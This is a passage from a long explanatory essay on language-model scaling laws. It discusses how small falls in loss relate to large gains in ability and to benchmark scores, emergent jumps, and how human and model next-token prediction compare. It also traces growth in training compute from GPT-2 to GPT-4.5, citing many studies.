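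If those changes are real, they contradict the claim that data affect only the multipliers. But the fits leave some doubt, because larger exponents nearly always came with larger multipliers across the filtered versions. Over a limited range, raising both can produce almost the same curve. Some fits also apparently had practically no floor, since the scale on the chart of fitted floors runs down to 10⁻⁴⁵. Ardalani and colleagues have good evidence that the choice of data changes the scaling curve, but weaker evidence that it changes the exponent.

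A larger exponent isn't always useful. TinyStories has a larger predicted exponent than WikiText, but a developer who switched to simple stories would be training a model for an easier task.

### Can a different network raise it?

Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether another kind of network could learn more from the same text. On artificial data with a simple hierarchical structure, convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, can learn faster than transformers. Nobody knows whether this is also true for natural language.

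If the softmax explanation is right, changing how the network makes sharp choices might make the loss fall faster. Liu and colleagues propose training algorithms that are better at changing the direction of the network's weights, and models that choose a token through a series of smaller decisions instead of scoring the whole vocabulary at once. The second change may not be enough if attention is the bottleneck, so the later paper suggests building in assumptions about which context matters, which would reduce how sharply attention needs to concentrate.

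These proposals have not been shown to work. Muon, a newer training algorithm, seems to speed up training by a constant factor but leaves the exponent about the same. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore also consider the possibility that intelligence inherently requires picking out a few relevant details from a vast number. If so, the one-third exponent may be unavoidable.

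## How can a small fall in loss be a large gain?

Even if nobody finds a way to make the loss fall faster, a fall of a few percent can accompany a large change in what a model can do. The loss is a logarithm averaged over every token in a text, while the usefulness of an answer often depends on a few crucial tokens or a long run of correct steps. Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that if each halving of the error takes a million times more compute, "probably it's game over" by the third halving. This reasoning measures improvement by the percentage fall in the loss, so it may understate the gain, though we can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether it does.

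### The loss is already a logarithm

Halving the loss from 3 nats to 1.5 reduces the perplexity from 20 to 4.5, but halving it from 6 nats to 3 reduces the perplexity from 403 to 20. The proportional change in the model's probabilities depends on how many nats the loss falls by, not on the percentage fall. A fall of 0.1 nats raises the probability of the true token by about 10.5 percent (as a geometric average), whether the loss goes from 3.0 to 2.9 or from 2.0 to 1.9.

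The compute needed for a halving thus depends on which measure we halve. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, which gives the millionfold figure for halving the loss, halving the perplexity from 40 to 20 takes about 64 times as much compute, and halving it from 20 to 10 takes about 190 times as much again.

These units are easy to confuse. Gwern Branwen's influential essay on GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73, and concluded that the loss had halved. The first figure is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10, so it is in bits, but the formula behind the second appears to give nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss would be 2.3, and the fall would be about a quarter. The leap in ability that impressed Branwen came with a much smaller fall in loss than the essay states.

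Converting loss to perplexity doesn't make the model any better, and perplexity doesn't measure usefulness any more directly than loss does. Perplexity also has a floor, about 6.2 under the refitted Chinchilla law, and near it even large increases in compute lower perplexity by only a small percentage.

### Small differences add up over a text

A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. For a text of n tokens with an average loss of L,

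P(text) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ = e^(−nL)

A second model whose loss is lower by ΔL gives the text a probability e^(nΔL) times higher, so its advantage grows exponentially with the text's length n.

Suppose a developer increases compute 70-fold, from 3 × 10²³ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For comparison, Ord estimates that each step in the GPT series, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last. The results below use the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues and the best split at each budget.

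| Measure | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.994 nats | 1.900 nats | 4.7% lower |
| Perplexity | 7.34 | 6.69 | 9% lower |
| Excess loss | 0.177 nats | 0.083 nats | 53% lower |
| Probability of a 1,000-token text | e^−1994 | e^−1900 | e^94 times higher |

In this illustration, the loss falls by 0.094 nats, which makes a typical token about 10 percent more likely. Over 1,000 tokens, the true text becomes about e^94 times more likely, or nearly 10⁴¹ times. The numbers are not measured losses of GPT-3, GPT-4 or any other named model.

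The last figure sounds more impressive than it is, because both probabilities are so small that neither model would ever produce that exact text by chance. A more modest measure is how much text it takes to tell a model from the real source. If a judge knows the true probabilities, starts with even odds, and reads genuine text, each token adds evidence against the model equal, on average, to the model's excess loss. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires about 3 nats of evidence, which takes about 17 tokens with the weaker model and 36 with the stronger one. By this measure, 70 times more compute makes the model about twice as good.

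A model's usefulness also doesn't depend only on how well it predicts text. Liu and colleagues' models had nearly the same bits per byte, but the one with the conventional tokenizer averaged 39.8 on a set of tests, while the versions with multi-word tokens averaged 42.9 to 43.8, according to figures that Kim (2025) reproduces in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*.

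One reason is that the loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence c every time and is right on a share a of them. Its loss is

L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80 percent of the time with 80 percent confidence has a loss of 0.50 nats. One that is right 90 percent of the time with 99.9 percent confidence has a loss of 0.69, because its loss on each mistake is 6.9 nats. The second model is more accurate, but choosing by loss would favor the first. Veličković and colleagues followed a small model through training and found that such wrong choices arose mainly when the test data differed from the training data.

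In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) split the loss of 32 models into three parts, called error-entropy, self-alignment and confidence. Only error-entropy fell as a power law as the models grew, and the other two hardly changed. Since error-entropy makes up a smaller share of the loss in larger models, a small percentage fall in the total can come from a larger percentage fall in error-entropy.

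### Where in the text the gain falls

We can't tell from an average which tokens became easier to predict. Suppose the whole 0.094-nat fall in the example came from 5 percent of the tokens, spread evenly among them. The loss on each of those tokens would fall by 1.88 nats, which makes the token about 6.5 times as likely. A token with a probability of 0.1 would rise to about 0.65, so the model would go from usually missing it to usually getting it right.

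Branwen argued in 2020 that late in training, a small fall in loss can be a large gain. A program that has learned nothing needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings that down to about 5, learning words brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together brings it below 3. At about 2 bits the model's sentences begin to make sense, and the remaining errors are rare and often depend on distant words. Branwen's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. Guessing the pronoun at random adds one bit, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Contradictions across a passage, such as calling someone dead ten sentences after calling them alive, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

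Branwen concluded that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that removing the final fractions of a bit of loss takes the most intelligence. He compares these reductions to rare decisions in life. People carry out everyday actions about equally well, but a single bad choice among millions can put someone in prison.

Under the refitted law, doubling the compute at around 10²⁴ FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.017 nats per token, or 0.005 bits per character at 4.5 characters per token. That reduction could be the sum of about 50 separate improvements of 0.0001 bits per character each.

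But the same reasoning supports a pessimistic conclusion. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that most of the abilities people care about depend on a final reduction in loss that is too small for an ordinary test set to detect and that no feasible amount of compute might achieve. Enthusiasts reply that GPT-3 was already meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. Branwen had raised doubts like the essay's, including that a model might keep absorbing literal facts without ever learning to reason.

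In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of mixed text, mathematics and code, and tracked its loss on each token in a fixed validation set. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short stretch of training, and settled on a lower plateau. Many of these drops came early and progressively fewer came later, so together they added up to a smooth power law. The median drop was about 0.8 nats, which means the model assigned the token about 2.3 times as much probability as before. If every drop were that size, about 12 percent of the tokens would need to have one for the average loss to fall by 0.094 nats.

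The order of learning partly fits Branwen's account. Tokens from books, papers and general web pages came first, then mathematics and factual knowledge, and explicit reasoning and code came late. Tokens that depend on long stretches of context came later than those a model can predict from a few preceding words. But rare tokens also came later, so late gains can include obscure names and facts as well as reasoning. Wang and colleagues fitted a single step to each token, which may make learning look more abrupt than it is. As a check, they used the timing of the steps and one shared step shape to reconstruct how fast the total loss fell. In four tests on small models, the reconstruction accounted for at least 95 percent of the variation.

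Two comparisons between pairs of models also found that the difference in loss was concentrated in a minority of tokens. One of them, *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), compared models that started training with larger or smaller random weights. On most of the 4 billion validation tokens, the better model did about the same or slightly worse. Its lower average loss came from large gains on a minority. The gains were greatest on fairly hard tokens, but not on the very hardest, which were mostly noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict. Both models were the same size, so this is only indirect evidence about extra compute.

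*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger model was 4.8 times as accurate on AIME, a mathematics competition. Both models then read the same 7.6 million tokens of the larger model's answers, and their top choices for the next token differed on only 10.8 percent of them. Another language model judged that the difference changed the course of the reasoning on 4.9 percent of all tokens, and on 2.8 percent in mathematics. When the larger model chose about 13 percent of the tokens and the smaller model chose the rest, accuracy was 4.6 times that of the smaller model alone.

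This is the best evidence here that a few tokens can decide whether an answer is right, though it concerns top choices rather than loss. More than half of the differences were neutral differences in style, such as "let us" in place of "let's". A model that learned to match those choices would have a lower loss without reasoning any better.

Kim presents evidence against the idea that rare, difficult words account for the gains. In the Pythia family, the average loss on the 2,500 most common words fell from 4.48 nats in the 160-million-parameter model to 3.38 in the 6.9-billion one. Kim concludes that larger models improve mainly by predicting common words better. The paper's other figures only partly support this. The total loss fell from 4.32 nats to 2.26, while the common words' share of it rose from about 48 percent to almost 70. Multiplying the total loss by that share for each model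 shows that common words supplied only about a quarter of the whole fall, though they supplied most of the smaller fall between the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models. Common words can also be hard to predict. In Branwen's example, the difficulty is choosing between "he" and "she", which are among the most common words in English.

Averaging can also conceal failures. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves this for many transformers that copy strings of 0s and 1s. If a model can copy an endlessly long string with complete certainty, it must copy some other long strings wrongly, even though its average loss on them approaches zero. In experiments, Veličković and colleagues used a string of 0s and the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings grew longer, the losses on the two converged while the chance of copying the final 1 collapsed. Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma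 3 model followed the same trend, with some noise. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes a similar problem with ordinary long texts. Average perplexity failed to track comprehension in several studies, although an improved version of the measure did better.

### Errors multiply in long tasks

Many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't repair a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

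n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.693/(1 − p)

| Success per step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | about 69 |
| 99.5% | about 138 |
| 99.9% | about 693 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent would barely show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete because it halves the error rate. Halving the error rate may itself take a lot of compute, however. If the error rate fell in proportion to the excess loss, each doubling of task length would take about 49 times as much compute under the refitted law.

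*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether larger models stay accurate for longer on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model had a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The test used models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the Gemma 3 family, with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

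All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. A one-step test would have missed most of this difference. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. If its success rate were the same at every step, that rate would be at most about 95.5 percent, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

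The success rate fell during the task because errors led to more errors. Sinha and colleagues showed this by editing the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors they put in, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at that turn when the record was fully correct, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering weren't affected by errors in the record.

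Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps that models could complete in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without reasoning, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because models working on real tasks can notice and correct their mistakes. Ord had proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need for the task. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a 70-minute task would then have a 99 percent chance of completing a one-minute task. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord accepts a later analysis by Gus Hamilton, which found that the failure rate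 per minute declines as tasks get longer. Hamilton's estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 99 percent of the time differ 20-fold from those of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Reliability on short tasks is therefore a poor guide to performance on long ones, and vice versa.

The success rate per step is also a different measure from the loss. Sinha and colleagues didn't measure how their models' losses related to the number of turns the models lasted, and the largest improvements came from reasoning before answering, which uses extra compute each time a model runs. Their experiment shows that small gains in reliability can matter a great deal, but not how much more reliable a model would be if its loss fell by 0.094 nats.

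## How well does loss predict what a model can do?

For models trained on the same data, loss predicts the average score over many tasks well. It poorly predicts how a model will score on a single task, how models trained on different data will compare, and what a model can do after further training. Most of the evidence for a close link between loss and ability dates from 2020 to 2024, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have narrowed the conditions under which that link holds.

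### Average scores follow the loss

Gadre and colleagues, whose 104 models also showed that over-training leaves the scaling exponent nearly unchanged, tested their models on tasks such as answering questions about a passage and choosing the likeliest continuation of a story. They started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one small model beat chance by 10 percentage points. The average error on those 17 followed the formula

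average error = c − k × e^(−gL)

where L is the loss on held-out web text, and c, k and g are fitted constants. Under this formula, equal falls in loss are worth more as the loss gets lower. Each further fall of 0.1 nats removes e^(0.1g) times as much error as the one before.

Under the formula, even a model whose loss had fallen to the entropy floor E would have an average error of c − k × e^(−gE). When loss is close to E, the error above that minimum is roughly proportional to the loss above E, so halving either takes about the same compute.

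Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to six models and used it to predict the error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times more compute than the six together. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training data | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | OpenBookQA (elementary science) | HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | Average of 17 tasks |
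|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

If the true error rate on HellaSwag were 30 percent, a prediction that missed by 80 percent would be either 54 or 6 percent. The average across tasks is much easier to predict because misses on single tasks partly cancel. The 0.05 percent figure was probably also partly luck, since the miss grew to 10.6 percent when the researchers left the largest of the six models out of the fit.

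Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether a model's performance at a given loss depends on how it reached that loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 sets of questions. A small model trained on more text can have the same loss as a large model trained on less, and at equal loss their scores were indistinguishable. Another 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, largely fell on the same curves of score against loss.

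The correlations between loss and score ranged from −0.99 on trivia questions to −0.83 on mathematics problems in Chinese. These figures overstate the link, because any two things that improve during training will be correlated. The overlap in results between models of different sizes is better evidence, and it suggests that, with the data and the type of network fixed, extra parameters and text improve scores to the extent that they lower the loss.

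*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public models from many organisations, with different tokenizers, designs and training data. It measured each model's loss in bits per character on recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared it with scores on 12 benchmarks (standard tests). Scores fell in nearly a straight line as loss rose, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each of the three areas and −0.93 across all three together. In the combined data, a model's average score was typically about 3 percentage points from the line.

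Bits per character had to be measured on text that matched the task. Measurements on mathematics papers predicted mathematics scores much better than measurements on web pages did. Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because the models' training data probably included some of the test questions. They nevertheless called the straight-line relationship a "universal principle", a claim that later work did not support.

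### Newer models and single tasks

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with several newer, advanced code models and found no clear correlation. The researchers then tested more programming languages and more kinds of work, including repairing and explaining code, and measured bits per character on code the models had not been trained on. This time the logarithm of the score fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.956.

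On that curve, each equal drop in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. The curve is Gadre and colleagues' formula with c equal to 1. The fit is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing both versions, and no score can keep growing by the same factor as it nears 100 percent. Still, both formulas support Gwern Branwen's view that the last reductions in loss, which take the most compute, are worth the most per nat.

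Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 of Gadre and colleagues' tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to show a pattern, or had no trend at all.

Loss can still be relevant to the other 61 percent of tasks, since models with lower loss also do better on tasks where scores jump. Many of the tasks may also have been too hard for models this small, which had failed the original test of beating chance by 10 points on 29 of the 46. But some irregular results came from details of the experiment. On a set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data but improved steadily in another group's, which used a different number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no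 questions, the other group's data showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Later that year, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reported a more optimistic result, that benchmark accuracy can be predicted directly from training compute without using the loss.

### Sudden jumps

Some abilities, which researchers call emergent, seem to appear abruptly as models grow. An early example is in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Arithmetic scores jumped between the 13-billion-parameter version and the 175-billion-parameter version. The larger version was reliable at two-digit sums and usually right on three-digit ones. If important abilities appear this way, researchers can't predict them from a smooth loss curve.

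Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model's loss on each token is L, its chance of getting the whole answer right is e^(−5L).

| Loss per answer token (nats) | Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all five right |
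|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 29% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 54% |

The loss halves from each row to the next, but the score stays near zero for the first two rows and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 0.7 percent chance of answering each question correctly would score zero on about half of all 100-question tests, and a reader would conclude that it lacked the ability. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo switched to continuous measures, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

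This explains many cases, but probably not all. In Du and colleagues' experiments, scores on four of the 12 question sets (two exams and two sets of mathematics problems) stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to climb. Like any loss, this figure holds only for their text and tokenizer. The exam questions are multiple choice, so the model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right. The threshold also remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option.

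A third measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so lower is better. Du and colleagues point out that the score can improve without the model getting better at the task. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5, and one that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. The second model scores better only because it is less confident, since neither can identify the right answer better than chance.

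Later work also suggests that some jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that jumps remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script even when the measure is changed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including KL divergence and the vocabulary a model uses, though these measures describe the model's text rather than its success at tasks. Real jumps would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the loss on single tokens falls in steps, which average out to a smooth curve. Performance on a test that depends on one late step would then jump even with a perfect measure.

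Researchers can avoid some of the trouble by measuring the model's loss on a task's correct answers. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) found this loss steadier than accuracy on single tasks.

### Close to the entropy floor

In 2020, Henighan and colleagues tested whether a model's ability can still rise substantially when its total loss can barely fall. They used models that generate images of 32 by 32 pixels one colour value at a time. Above about 10 million parameters, the models' loss was already close to its fitted floor. By their formula, growing from 10 million to 100 million parameters lowers the total loss by only about 2 percent, from 2.41 to 2.36 nats.

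Henighan and colleagues then took models of different sizes, replaced the final layer with a classifier and trained them further to recognise the objects in ImageNet photographs. The error rate kept falling as a power law in model size, even at sizes where the loss curve flattened. Models of the same sizes trained from scratch as classifiers stopped improving much earlier because they overfitted, learning the training images too closely. The researchers concluded that much of the information about what an image shows may lie in the "last few bits" of the loss.

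The excess loss may explain this. According to the formula, it falls by 26 percent between 10 million and 100 million parameters, as it does with any other tenfold increase. Classification seems to have improved with the excess loss, which was still falling steadily, rather than with the total loss, which was mostly unpredictable noise. This supports treating the excess as the better measure of progress, but the evidence comes from small images, and classification itself improved as a power law, so further gains took more and more compute.

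Loss can't distinguish between models that have reached the floor, even when their abilities differ. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the floor exactly. They trained networks of 2 million to 730 million parameters to fill in missing words until the loss was practically at the floor, then tested them on related classification tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Models also kept getting better at the tasks with further training after the loss had stopped falling.

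Their most striking comparison was between a trained network and an imaginary model that looks up the exact probability of every possible word. The imaginary model has the lowest possible loss, but a simple classifier did worse using its probabilities than using the trained network's internal representations. Two models can therefore predict equally well but differ in how usefully they represent information. Du and colleagues found no such differences on real text, perhaps because their models were further from the lowest possible loss. If so, equal loss may become a weaker sign of equal ability as models improve.

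### Different data and later training

The link between loss and ability is weakest when the training data differ. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of questions asked in conversation. The RedPajama models did better at a given loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code. Because the result depends on the text used to measure loss, a developer can't use loss to tell which training data are better without already knowing which text matters for the task.

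Even the loss on the task itself can be a poor guide to performance. *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) examined models trained on one collection of text and then on translation. More text in the first stage always lowered the loss on translation, but when that text was poorly suited to the task, translation quality scores did not always rise.

By late 2026, researchers had settled on the narrower claim that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they were trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that this holds across changes in size, network design and even tokenizer. Lourie and Cho, who had stressed the failures a year earlier, now use it as a working assumption. It lets them compare network designs by loss alone, using models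 of 4 million to 268 million parameters, which are too small to do well on most tests. They think research on better data needs other methods.

Post-training, which follows pre-training, further weakens the link between loss and ability. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions, answer in a useful form or reason through problems, and they aim for better results on tasks rather than a lower loss on general text. Huang and colleagues left post-trained models out of their main comparison because such models learn to predict responses to queries, so their loss on arbitrary text no longer measures what they were built to do. Gadre and colleagues also left out post-training.

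Xuyang and colleagues' experiment shows that a little further training can change a model's score. Many of their code models could solve a problem but left the answer blank or gave it in a form the test couldn't read. The researchers briefly trained each model on 4,995 examples of properly formatted answers, most drawn from sources like those the models had already seen. After this training, StarCoder2-3B's empty answers on a programming test fell from 136 to 1.

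A higher score after such training can also overstate how much a model has improved, because the model may only have become better at taking one kind of test. Huang and colleagues cite researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who added multiple-choice questions to a model's training data. The model's scores on multiple-choice exams rose by more than 10 points, but its scores on a trivia test with open answers didn't change.

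### People predict text worse than small models do

A natural way to interpret a model's loss is to compare it with a person's. Steve Omohundro made an early comparison in a 2020 presentation, using an indirect estimate for people. It gave people a perplexity of about 12 per word and GPT-3 one of 20.5, which suggested that models had a long way to go. To estimate the figure for people, researchers had asked volunteers to rate how human various sentences sounded, fitted a curve to the ratings of weak language models, and extended it far beyond the data.

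Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, ran two experiments on how well people predict ordinary web text. In the first, 60 people worked through passages token by token, guessing each token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

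Models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens, not just to guess the most likely one, so the second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Because people can't state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, the 54 participants saw a passage and only two candidates for the next token. One was the true token and the other came from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Participants estimated the probability that the first candidate was the true one, choosing from 11 options ranging from 1 to 99 percent.

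Such comparisons are enough to recover a probability. If r(x) is how likely a person thinks token x is relative to the true token, then

probability of the true token = 1 / Σ r(x)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including the true token, for which r is 1. If someone thinks that all the other tokens together are three times as likely as the true one, the sum is 4 and the probability is 25 percent. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a sample of tokens, giving more weight to those that GPT-2 rarely suggests. They applied the same method to language models, and people came out worse than GPT-2 small.

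The direction of the gap between people and models is more certain than its size. The second experiment used only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at giving precise probabilities, an error that the loss penalizes heavily. In the first experiment, the way tokenizers split words also put people at a disadvantage, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. But another group had found a similar result on a podcast transcript, where 50 people together guessed 28 percent of the words correctly and GPT-2 guessed 36 percent.

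GPT-2 predicted text better than people do but wrote far less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh all of them. A predictor also gains from knowing many details irrelevant to good writing, such as how often a rare surname occurs. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge than any person, and could still be poor at planning.

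Small language models became better than people at predicting text while they were still much worse at most things people use language for, so human-level loss doesn't imply human-level ability. A forecast that human-level AI would arrive when a model's loss matched a human reader's would have put its arrival before GPT-3.

### Gary Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of deep learning, argued in 2022 that the scaling laws measure the wrong thing. Marcus (2025) repeats the argument in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, an opinion piece for *Fortune*. Kaplan and colleagues measured how well models predict words, which Marcus does not consider the "deep comprehension" that true AI would require. He adds that models can score well on benchmarks without having the abilities the benchmarks are meant to test,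 and that scaling laws are observed patterns that may stop holding.

Much of this is right. The human comparison shows that a model can predict text better than people without understanding it better. The Qwen and DeepSeek cases show that benchmark scores can rise for reasons unrelated to understanding. And developers can't use any scaling law for loss to predict which abilities the next model will have.

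Across models from many organisations, those with lower loss scored better in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In Du and colleagues' experiments, models could do school mathematics only when their loss was below a certain level. The objection therefore goes too far if it means that loss has little to do with anything we want. Critics can reply that none of these tests measures comprehension, but Marcus's article offers no test that would and relies instead on examples of mistakes.

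One of those examples is Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company trained with 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and which still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. That is roughly what we should expect from the scaling laws. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, 15 times more compute cuts the excess loss by about 38 percent, which should make mistakes rarer without eliminating them. Grok 3's mistakes are evidence against people who promised that one more increase in scale would make models reliable, but they don't show that the extra compute didn't help.

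Marcus also expected that letting models reason for longer would help mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* provides some support for a difference between fields. It compares the best scores on benchmarks where the leading models have similar scores. The top scores are nearly perfect on the mathematics benchmarks but well below the maximum on most of the writing benchmarks. This fits the paper's argument that writing has a lower reliability ceiling, so the lower scores need not mean that the models fail to understand the text.

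Later results are stronger evidence against Marcus's February 2025 judgement that developers were making only "mild improvements" without fixing unreliability. In the running-sum tests by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning models stayed accurate over far more steps than models that answered immediately. But this gain also supports Marcus's narrower claim about pure scaling, because it came largely from training models to reason and giving them time to do so, and pre-training loss measures neither.

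## What has extra training compute bought in practice?

Extra training compute has made models noticeably better, but where researchers have tried to estimate the gain from each tenfold increase, it has been modest. Professionals finished their work roughly 6 to 12 percent faster with a model trained on ten times more compute. When models worked alone, the same increase raised their scores by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Since 2023, much of the improvement in models has come from other sources: better methods, reinforcement learning after pre-training, and more computation each time a model answers.

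### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Forethought's essay puts the training compute of GPT-2 at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, which roughly halves the excess loss under the refitted Chinchilla law. Toby Ord accepts that both steps produced a clear leap. But he argues that we would hope for a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources in any other part of life, and that we would normally conclude an approach was scaling badly if it needed such an increase every time.

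This is a fair warning against judging returns by impressions, but "perceptible" would describe a small gain as well as a very large one.

Training methods also improved between models. Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, that training compute grew about fourfold a year while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore grew about twelvefold a year. Nearly three years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, long enough for the threefold yearly gains from better methods to compound to a factor of about 20. Combined with the 70-fold increase in training compute, this means the leap that users noticed may have taken some 1,400 times more effective compute.

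Later measurements suggest slower progress in methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these are a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. The experiments used far less compute than leading models do, and some improvements may help more at larger scale.

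### GPT-4.5 and the pause in pre-training

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its size, training data or methods. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* suggests that it may have used ten times more compute than its predecessor, GPT-4o, based on a remark by the company about what each new order of magnitude of compute brings. The AI newsletter Interconnects, in *GPT-4.5*, also reports a factor of ten, but relative to GPT-4, and notes that five times the parameters and twice the data would give that increase. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about three times GPT-4's compute, and labels the estimate low-precision.

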